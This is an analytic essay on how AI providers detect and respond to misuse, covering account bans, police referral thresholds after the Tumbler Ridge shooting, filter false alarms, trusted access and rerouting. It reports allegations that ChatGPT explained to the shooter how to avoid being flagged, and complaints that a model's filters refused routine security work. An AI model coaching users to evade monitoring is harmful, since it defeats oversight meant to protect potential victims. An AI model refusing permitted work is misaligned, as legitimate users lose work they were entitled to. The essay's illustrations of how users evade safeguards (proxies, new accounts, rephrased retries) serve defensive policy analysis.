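An account ban works only if it comes before the model has given the user the help they need. In a slow attack, the model can give that help months or years before the harm occurs.

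One user in Anthropic's September 2026 report had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application concerned a state-associated laboratory and took Claude about an hour. The user was a customer of one of the resellers described earlier. The account was new and had a randomly generated email address, and Anthropic traced its logins to proxies that a banned network of accounts had also used. Claude's biological filter did not block the request because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. As with the chikungunya research, Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

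Suppose a malicious user needed only one such document, and the provider's latency averaged ten days. Under the exponential assumptions used earlier, the chance of a ban before the document was finished would be 1 ÷ (1 + 240), or about 0.4%. To have a 90% chance of banning the user in time, the provider would need a mean latency of under seven minutes.

The user still has to carry out the plan. If the laboratory work took two years on average, and the authorities needed an average of 90 days to act after the provider's ten days, they would intervene in time in about 88% of cases. The provider would have detected the misuse on the same day in both calculations, and only its warning to the authorities could still help prevent the harm.

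A ban can achieve more when the user needs help throughout. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a region where Claude isn't available had been using it for work on avian influenza. The researcher had connected through rented American servers and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the newer models block this kind of research, so all the exchanges took place on two older models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Claude helped to plan studies, analyse data and edit text. Anthropic judged that this help was limited and mostly clerical, and that the research plan was at a very early stage.

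If a researcher like this would have used Claude for 20 weeks, a ban after four weeks would remove 80% of the help, but not necessarily prevent 80% of the research. If Claude saved one working day a week, losing it for 16 weeks would delay the project by 16 working days. The delay would be shorter if the researcher regained access, as the operator of the life-science relay did within days of the relay's ban.

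Users who already have a complete design may also need the model again, because physical projects often fail in ways nobody planned for. The missile engineers in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. If Anthropic had banned them before the test, they would have had to find the fault without Claude. Their offline simulation toolkit made them less dependent on the model, but a simulation may not explain a failure in the field.

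### Who else can use the remaining time

Companies that sell custom-made DNA can intervene after the planning is over. Before they ship an order, they can compare it with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have committed to both. This screening is a restriction in advance, but it applies to a single purchase and doesn't limit what anyone can ask an AI model. It also covers customers who got their plan months earlier or never used AI.

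A DNA seller's check is partly independent of the AI provider's. Someone may describe a project misleadingly to Claude, but the seller can examine the DNA they order. A good cover story can still get past the seller's check on the customer, because a real laboratory has an address and a record of legitimate purchases.

The software that compares sequences can also miss dangerous proteins. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening programs had failed to recognise some versions redesigned with AI. After an update, the programs caught 97% of the versions most likely to work.

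Some laboratories don't need to order anything. In the avian influenza case, the data suggested to Anthropic that the researcher's group probably already had access to the viruses it wanted to study. Suppose warnings from AI providers would stop half of all dangerous projects. Suppose also that half of all dangerous projects need to buy DNA, and that sellers would stop 80% of those. If the two checks are independent, DNA screening raises the share stopped from 50% to 70%. Perfect screening would raise it only to 75%.

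A warning also helps only if whoever receives it is willing to act. Police can visit someone who is planning a shooting, but they are unlikely to shut down a laboratory that their own government supports. Other governments would have to use diplomacy or trade restrictions, which may take longer to work than the project takes to finish. Cochran makes a similar objection to nuclear inspections, arguing that even prompt detection is little use if the response takes too long.

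### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Early detection did not prevent the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. The shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, had used ChatGPT as a chatbot, not as an agent, but the timing problem is the same.

| Event | Time left before the attack |
|---|---|
| Van Rootselaar tells ChatGPT about violent thoughts, spring 2025, according to a lawsuit | About 8 to 11 months |
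| OpenAI flags, reviews and bans the account, June 2025 | About 8 months |
| Van Rootselaar opens a second account after the ban | Unknown |
| Last exchanges with ChatGPT, 10 February 2026, according to *Mother Jones* | Less than a day |
| OpenAI discovers the second account | None |

The first entry comes from *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026). If that entry is right, OpenAI took at most a few months to recognise the danger and had most of the year's warning left, so on speed alone it was in time to step in.

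OpenAI acknowledges the main facts. In the letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary confirmed that the company had a system for finding banned users who return. The system missed Van Rootselaar's second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public and then reported to the police. By then, Van Rootselaar had killed her mother and younger brother at home, five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

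*The Wall Street Journal* reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police in June 2025, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that staff recommended alerting them and that the company's leaders did not act on the advice.

Mark Follman, an editor at *Mother Jones*, said he had reviewed large parts of the chat history. He reported that ChatGPT had explained to Van Rootselaar why OpenAI had flagged the first account and how to avoid being flagged again. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) noted that the magazine had not described its sources. The evidence is now stronger because court documents released on 8 December quote the conversations directly, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter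 plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

The two sides still disagree about what role the conversations played. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT generated elaborate shooting scenarios and helped with a weapon part, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), and counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help. Those numbers don't contradict the allegations, since a chatbot can refuse many requests and still answer a dangerous one.

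OpenAI also told the court that after updates in the autumn of 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the changes and threatened to switch to another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This may mean that stricter safeguards worked, or only that she went elsewhere. Someone who already has a gun and knows the school doesn't need a chatbot to attack it, so even a ban that permanently kept her off ChatGPT might not have prevented the shooting.

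More than 30 victims' families and survivors have sued OpenAI in California. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed a wave of new suits in September on the company's withdrawal from mediation. The province filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

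*OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. On 7 December it asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that four days earlier the judge had rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret, allowing only narrow redactions, such as guidance on making weapons. That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

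### How early should a provider tell the police?

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it might refer users to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. To protect users' privacy, it did not refer cases of self-harm.

OpenAI now notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, and no longer requires that the user has mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds for automated flags.

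It is unclear when the looser rule began or how far back it applies. O'Leary said the work on it took place "several months" before the letter, and Global News asked for the exact date but got no answer. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also apply the new standard to cases it had flagged in the past. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

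Requiring a threat to be imminent conflicts with the main advantage of long preparation. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, v the chance that a referral would prevent it, H the harm of the attack and C the cost of a needless referral. The expected benefit of a referral is p × v × H, and its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Referring the user is worthwhile when:

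p > C ÷ (C + v × H)

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless referral. If police have months to act and a 50% chance of preventing the attack, a referral is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 0.2%. If they have a day and a 5% chance, the probability has to be above about 2%. A provider can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence when police have more time, but a rule that allows referral only when an attack is imminent makes it wait until they have less.

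But waiting also gives the provider more evidence. Most people who write about violence never attack anyone. They may be angry, writing a novel or asking about the news, and a few more weeks of conversation may make that clear. A provider that immediately bans the user loses this evidence, unless it can find the user's next account.

The calculation also treats each referral separately, but a large service would make many. At a threshold of 0.2%, police would visit about 500 harmless people for every attacker among the borderline cases. They could not investigate every referral carefully, so v would fall and the threshold would have to rise.

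Human review can reduce the number of needless referrals. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. An automated system flags 90 of them, along with one in 10,000 of the others.

| Stage | Users planning an attack | Other users | Other users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 90 | About 10,000 | 111 |
| After human review | 81 | About 500 | 6 |

The second row assumes that reviewers clear 95% of the harmless users and wrongly clear 10% of the attackers. Real reviewers may do worse, because they see only what people type. In a separate lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

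A needless referral can do serious damage. Police may arrive armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or question a teenager about a short story. The monitoring also affects every user, including those nobody reports. Al-Sibai describes people's anger when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might pass some to the police.

Loss of privacy can also make detection harder. Suppose the automated system recognises 90% of attackers who mention their plans to a chatbot. If 60% of attackers mention their plans, the system recognises 54% of all attackers. If fear of the police reduces the share who mention them to 30%, it recognises only 27%. People in distress who would never have hurt anyone may also stop asking for help.

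Companies can also warn people other than the police. OpenAI's parental controls can notify a parent when reviewers see signs that a teenager is in acute distress, and in April 2026 the company announced a similar feature for adults who choose a trusted contact. Such a warning is less intrusive than a report to the police, but it could be useless or dangerous if the contact is the person under threat. That person may be a relative, as Van Rootselaar's first victims were.

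The case for earlier referral to the police is therefore strongest when the potential harm is grave, a trained person has reviewed the whole history, and the police still have time to make their own inquiries. It is weak for a single violent message that only a classifier has flagged. The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025 was closer to the strong case, and OpenAI now says it would refer that account.

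A company that judges such cases in private has reason to refer too few users to the police, to avoid angering its users, or too many, to avoid lawsuits. Two weeks after the shooting, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged Canada's government to bring chatbots under its planned online harms law. Whoever sets the threshold for referral will need to know how many users a provider refers and how many of them the police consider dangerous. O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to working on the transparency of its police reports but doesn't include these figures.

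## When is it worth restricting everyone in advance?

Restricting everyone is worthwhile when it prevents enough additional harm to justify the trouble it causes honest users. A provider that already investigates misuse would prevent some harm without the restriction, so only the harm prevented beyond that counts in the restriction's favour. Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff instead compares an intervention with doing nothing.

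### A rule for deciding

Let p be the share of uses that are malicious, and H the harm of one completed misuse. A prior restriction averts a share a of that harm and late detection averts a share b, which comes from the timing and recovery sums earlier. The restriction costs each honest use an average of c. The provider should restrict when:

p × H × (a − b) > (1 − p) × c

Restricting everyone in advance is worthwhile when the extra harm averted per use exceeds the cost to honest users per use. Suppose one use in 100,000 is malicious, a restriction would avert 90% of the harm, and late detection would avert 60%. If a misuse does $10,000 of harm, the restriction is worth at most 0.00001 × $10,000 × 0.3, or about 3 cents per honest use. If a misuse does $100 million of harm, the restriction is worth up to about $300 per honest use.

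| Share averted by late detection (b) | Justified cost per use if H is $10,000 | Justified cost per use if H is $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 cents | $800 |
| 0.6 | 3 cents | $300 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 cents | $50 |

The figures for the larger harm depend on an implausibly high p. If people used agents a million times a day and one use in 100,000 was a $100 million misuse, the harm would come to $1 billion a day before any defence. Misuses that harmful must be far rarer. At one use in a billion, the justified cost in the middle row falls from $300 to 3 cents, the same as for the $10,000 harm.

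A narrower restriction can still be worth a lot. Suppose all the catastrophic misuses involve requests about altering viruses, which make up one use in 10,000. Among those requests, one in 100,000 is malicious, so restricting only those requests is again worth up to $300 per honest request. The case for restricting catastrophic misuse in advance therefore depends on finding a small group of uses that contains most of the danger.

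Providers that add a filter usually keep their investigators too. If the investigators avert 60% of the harm that gets past the filter, the two together avert 96%, which is 36 percentage points more than the investigators avert alone. The filter adds only 30 points if the investigators catch no one who gets past it.

### What false alarms cost

Most of c comes from false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the honest ones. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests is malicious.

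If each wrong block wastes $5 of someone's time, the false alarms cost about $50,000, or 5 cents per honest request. If each malicious request would lead to one misuse and late detection would prevent 60% of the harm, the filter is worth using only when a misuse does more than about $1,430 of harm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would lower that threshold to about $143.

Published figures rarely include the false alarm rate itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That share includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to trigger. But if they triggered in 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 was malicious, at most one in 500 triggered sessions could be malicious.

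The average also doesn't show which users the safeguards burden. If 4% of sessions involved security or biology, the safeguards could trigger in every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Security researchers complained about this in the days after the release. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team found that Fable refused anything even loosely connected with security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that it treated a request to write secure code as security work. He suspected the filter relied heavily on keywords.

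The law firm Mishcon de Reya reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, in which Fable's safeguards tripped on routine work that would be of no use to an attacker (*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 2026). The firm gives no error rate, and people whose requests went through had no reason to complain, so this evidence shows that the problem existed but not how common it was. The evidence also dates from June, and Anthropic has since adjusted the safeguards and released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, though it still says it wants fewer false positives.

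### Lessons from accident law

Lawmakers face a similar choice with dangerous activities. They can make people pay for the harm they cause (liability) or set safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between them. For misuse of agents, some of these support advance rules more strongly than others.

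| Consideration | When it favours rules in advance | Misuse of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The authority knows more than the people creating the risk | Users know their own purpose, and the provider often has to guess |
| Ability to pay | The harm may exceed what the wrongdoer owns | A thief has often spent or hidden the money |
| Chance of facing a lawsuit | The wrongdoer may escape | Fake accounts and stolen keys hide many wrongdoers |
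| Administrative cost | Checking everyone is cheap | A filter checks every request, while investigators look only at suspicious ones |

The second and third considerations favour restriction. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), a later survey, describes higher damages as the remedy when wrongdoers sometimes escape liability. If courts hold only one wrongdoer in 20 liable, damages must be 20 times the harm to deter as well as certain liability would. A thief who did $10,000 of harm would owe $200,000, which few thieves could pay. An account ban is a much weaker threat, since a replacement account may cost only a few dollars.

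Knowledge and administrative cost favour acting after harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) shows that enforcing a rule costs less if officials check people's behaviour only in those cases, so they can afford to examine each one more closely. If a thorough investigation costs $500, investigating a million requests would cost $500 million, but investigating the 100 that led to harm would cost $50,000. This is why a provider's investigators can read weeks of an account's history, while its filter has to be quick and cheap.

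The analogy is imperfect because Shavell writes about accidents. The threat of damages may persuade a careless factory owner to buy better equipment, but a criminal wants the harm to happen. Shavell's survey mentions another remedy for wrongdoers who cannot pay: making someone with some control over them liable. For agents, that could be the provider, which has money and is easy to find. A liable provider would have a reason to choose good restrictions. It might also block too much, because it would pay for the whole harm of a misuse but earn only part of the value of an honest use.

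### Combining the two

Legislators often combine safety rules set in advance with liability for harm afterward. A drug company has to test a medicine before selling it and can still face lawsuits if the medicine injures someone. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) showed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that when people are unsure what a court will require of them, safety rules can correct errors that liability alone leaves. When combined with liability, the rules should be looser than they would be without it.

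Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) set out the reasoning in a working paper with the same title. A firm chooses a level of precaution, x, which costs C(x). Its expected accident losses are A(x), and R(x) is the chance that a court will find its precaution inadequate. Society would want the firm to minimise C(x) + A(x), but the firm minimises:

C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

Because R(x), the probability that the firm is found liable, is less than 1, the firm ignores part of the loss and may take too little care. But extra care also makes a court less likely to find it liable, which may lead it to take too much. Either effect can be larger. A minimum standard helps when the firm would otherwise take too little care, and it can be fairly low because the threat of liability already supplies some of the incentive. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the published argument needs one more mild assumption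 to be complete.

A similar conclusion holds for filters, because each time a filter is made stricter, it tends to catch fewer additional misuses and block more additional honest requests. In the invented figures below, a million requests include 100 malicious ones that would each do $10,000 of harm, and a wrong block again costs $5. The last two columns add the remaining harm to the cost of the wrong blocks.

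| Filter | Misuses stopped | Honest requests blocked | Total loss if late detection averts 10% of the remaining harm | Total loss if it averts 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Loose | 70% | 0.1% | $275,000 | $35,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Strict | 97% | 5% | $277,000 | $253,000 |

The medium filter is best for a fast, irreversible harm, where late detection averts little, and the loose filter is best for a slow or reversible one. A provider that chose its filter without counting the harm its investigators avert would pick the medium one in both cases, and would block about 9,000 more honest requests than necessary when the harm is slow or reversible.

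### Keeping options open

These calculations assume that the provider knows p and H, but with a new model it usually doesn't. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies a comparable problem, the development of wild land whose future value is uncertain. The owner can put off building but can't restore the wilderness afterward. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) explains that an owner who ignores the chance of learning more undervalues preservation. Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

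Suppose opening a new capability to everyone would be worth $20 million to honest users in each half of the coming year. There is a 10% chance that criminals could use it to do $300 million of permanent harm. The provider has three choices:

- Opening it now is worth $40 million minus an expected loss of $30 million, or $10 million.
- Keeping it closed all year is worth nothing.
- Keeping it closed for six months, finding out whether it is dangerous and opening it only if it is safe is worth 90% of $20 million, or $18 million.

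A provider that overlooked the option of waiting would open the capability now. Waiting is better because the provider can still open the capability later, but it cannot undo the harm that opening it now could cause.

The example assumes that the provider learns the answer while it waits. Fisher and Hanemann likewise assume that information arrives regardless of what the decision-maker does. But a provider may have to offer a capability before it can learn how people misuse it. Opening it to a small group first is a compromise, though carefully chosen users may reveal little about how criminals would use it.

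The strongest reply to the case for advance restriction is that forgoing a benefit can be irreversible too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that because time runs in one direction, any loss is irreversible in a sense. If a filter delays a vaccine by six months, removing the filter later does not help the people who died in the meantime. Sunstein also argues that there are risks on all sides, so a rule requiring precautions against every risk would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

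This can reverse the result of the example. Suppose that during the six-month wait, defenders without the new capability would leave flaws in their software, creating a 10% chance of a break-in that does $150 million of permanent harm. Waiting is then worth $3 million, so opening the capability now, which is worth $10 million, is again the better choice.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes an argument of this kind about computer security. It rejects limiting the best models to a very small number of partners, because "attackers will not wait" and existing models already help them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells these models. The paper does not propose unrestricted release, however, and lists ways to tighten access after launch, such as stricter blocking, lower quotas and repeated identity checks. These measures make the decision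 to release easier to reverse, but they can't take back an exploit that someone has already built.

Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology filter on Fable 5 so that it wouldn't have to hold back the whole model while its researchers worked on a more precise filter. Suiche, despite his complaints, also preferred starting strict and loosening the limits later. That order makes sense if providers do loosen the limits, but they may be slow to, because they get more blame for a disaster than for thousands of small refusals.

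### Blocking a request or suspending an account

A provider that detects suspicious activity can block the request or suspend the whole account. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers whose software connects to its most capable hacking models temporarily lose access after enough suspicious activity. They can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. If a company gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can suspend one user after human review and warnings; otherwise, the whole company may lose access.

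A false alarm does more harm when it triggers a suspension than when it blocks a single request. If a security tester sends 100 requests a day and the filter wrongly flags one, the tester loses one request under a request-level block and 700 under a seven-day suspension.

*Cyber Safety* describes OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model. It says the company planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, because its trusted access programme would not suit some users. The current rules for connected software still include suspensions, so OpenAI uses both account-level and request-level measures at least there.

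Request-level checks have a weakness too, because a blocked attacker can try again. If a filter stops 95% of malicious requests and each rephrased attempt has an independent chance of passing, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one request through. The share of malicious requests a filter stops can therefore be much higher than a, the share of harm it averts.

Suspending the account after three blocks would cut the attacker's chance to 14%. But if the filter wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests, about 8% of honest users would be blocked three times within 100 requests. A provider could suspend fewer of them by having someone review each account first, but the attacker could keep trying during the review.

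Agents trigger filters more often than chatbots do because they read more. Anthropic checks everything its Opus 5 and 5.5 models read, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can lead to a restriction. If each document has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an agent reading 200 documents has an 18% chance of at least one. Anthropic says it also considers signs that an account is trustworthy, which should spare some established users from restrictions.

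### Sending requests to a weaker model

A provider can pass a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Fable's safeguards stop a request, Anthropic usually passes it to one of its Opus models. A few kinds of request, such as attempts to extract Fable's reasoning, get no answer. OpenAI likewise sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

Rerouting helps if the weaker model is good enough for honest work but not for the harm, and it prevents nothing if that model is just as useful for the crime. Suppose the weaker model provides 80% of the value of an honest task but only 30% of the help a criminal needs. A false alarm then costs $1 instead of the $5 it costs with an outright block. The filter keeps 70% of its benefit, so the benefit per dollar is three and a half times as high.

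The influenza researcher described earlier got only limited help from the older models that the filters left available. Other evidence is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's investigations up to August 2026, the only misuse involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models was one distillation campaign. Strict safeguards may have kept criminals away from those models, or criminals may have found the older ones good enough. If the older ones were good enough, the safeguards hindered honest users and prevented little harm.

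The same doubt applies across companies. The developer of the relay platform for life scientists wrote a test to check that biology questions Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model instead. The true value of *a* for a restriction is the share of harm it averts after wrongdoers have switched to the next best tool.

### When a filter cannot tell good from bad

Two of Anthropic's biology cases show a limit that better engineering may not remove. In one, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and then a system for designing improved versions of the toxins. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas covered molecules that paralyse as well as ones that relieve pain, and some of the compounds derive from toxins under international export controls. The work was part of a state-supported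 programme.

In the other case, a researcher redesigned various toxins for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The researcher wrote quarterly reports with Claude's help and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. The researcher may have had something to hide, or may only have wanted to protect unpublished work. Anthropic does not claim that either scientist intended harm.

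Anthropic's biology filter let most of this work through by design. It is meant to keep beginners from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to judge experts' research on new molecules. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions, not for the research.

If a drug designer and a weapons designer send the same request, a filter that checks only the request must treat them the same way, however strict it is. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because it lets the provider consider who is asking.

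### What trusted access changes

Trusted access splits users into groups with different values of p. Suppose a million requests for a risky capability include 100 malicious ones, and vetting approves the people behind 90% of the honest requests and 1% of the malicious ones.

| Group | Malicious requests | Share malicious | Justified cost of restriction per honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before vetting | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 cents |
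| Approved users | 1 | About 1 in 900,000 | 0.3 cents |
| Everyone else | 99 | About 1 in 1,000 | About $3 |

The last column again assumes $10,000 of harm per misuse, with a at 0.9 and b at 0.6. The provider can remove most restrictions for the approved group and justify much stricter ones for everyone else. The stricter restrictions burden honest users without approval, who make 10% of honest requests.

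OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, has several levels. Approval for Daybreak Blue covers a particular person or service, project and model. Daybreak Red, which gives access to specialist models, needs separate approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also list the network addresses they will connect from, which should make a stolen key harder to use elsewhere. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing in April 2026, and had extended it to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries by early June, according to cnBeta. Anthropic also runs a verification programme for security professionals who want to use Claude with fewer limits.

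Small organisations may struggle to qualify. OpenAI acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run such models, and plans to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. Independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them have a similar problem.

Vetting also works poorly for the people in the toxin cases. A scientist in a state programme may have a real name, a real laboratory and a long list of publications, and an identity check would confirm these without showing what the state plans to do with the results. The provider would have to judge the institution or the country instead, which would exclude many scientists doing ordinary medical research.

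### Keeping records and approving actions

Some measures apply to every user without blocking any requests. Anthropic requires data from all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days, even for customers whose earlier agreements promised no retention, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The company logs any staff access to the data, deletes nearly all of it after 30 days and does not train models on it.

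In the decision rule, keeping records raises b rather than a, because it helps investigators after the fact. It could therefore make a stricter filter unnecessary. But it reduces users' privacy, and Mishcon de Reya expects it to put off some of them. Thirty days of records are enough to reconstruct a three-hour break-in, but they cover only a sixth of a 180-day scheme unless the provider flags the account early and keeps its records for longer.

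OpenAI still allows some approved customers to have their data deleted immediately. For those customers, it blocks individual requests in addition to the usual suspensions. This fits the rule because b is lower without a history, which makes a stricter check at the start easier to justify.

Requiring human approval restricts only an agent's most dangerous steps. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed action with what the customer has authorised. The software should refuse unauthorised actions, hold unclear or high-risk ones until a person approves them, and stop if nobody is available to review them.

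Requiring approval in advance is practical if few actions need it. Anthropic's model classified 0.8% of agent actions as irreversible, so if only those needed approval, a task of 1,000 actions would require about eight approvals. At two minutes each, they would take 16 minutes, compared with more than 33 hours to approve every action. But this depends on labelling actions correctly, and a reviewer might never see a break-in made up of individually reversible steps.

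Approval also has to come from someone other than the wrongdoer. A second person at the customer's company could stop a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen key, as long as the thief cannot also approve the action.
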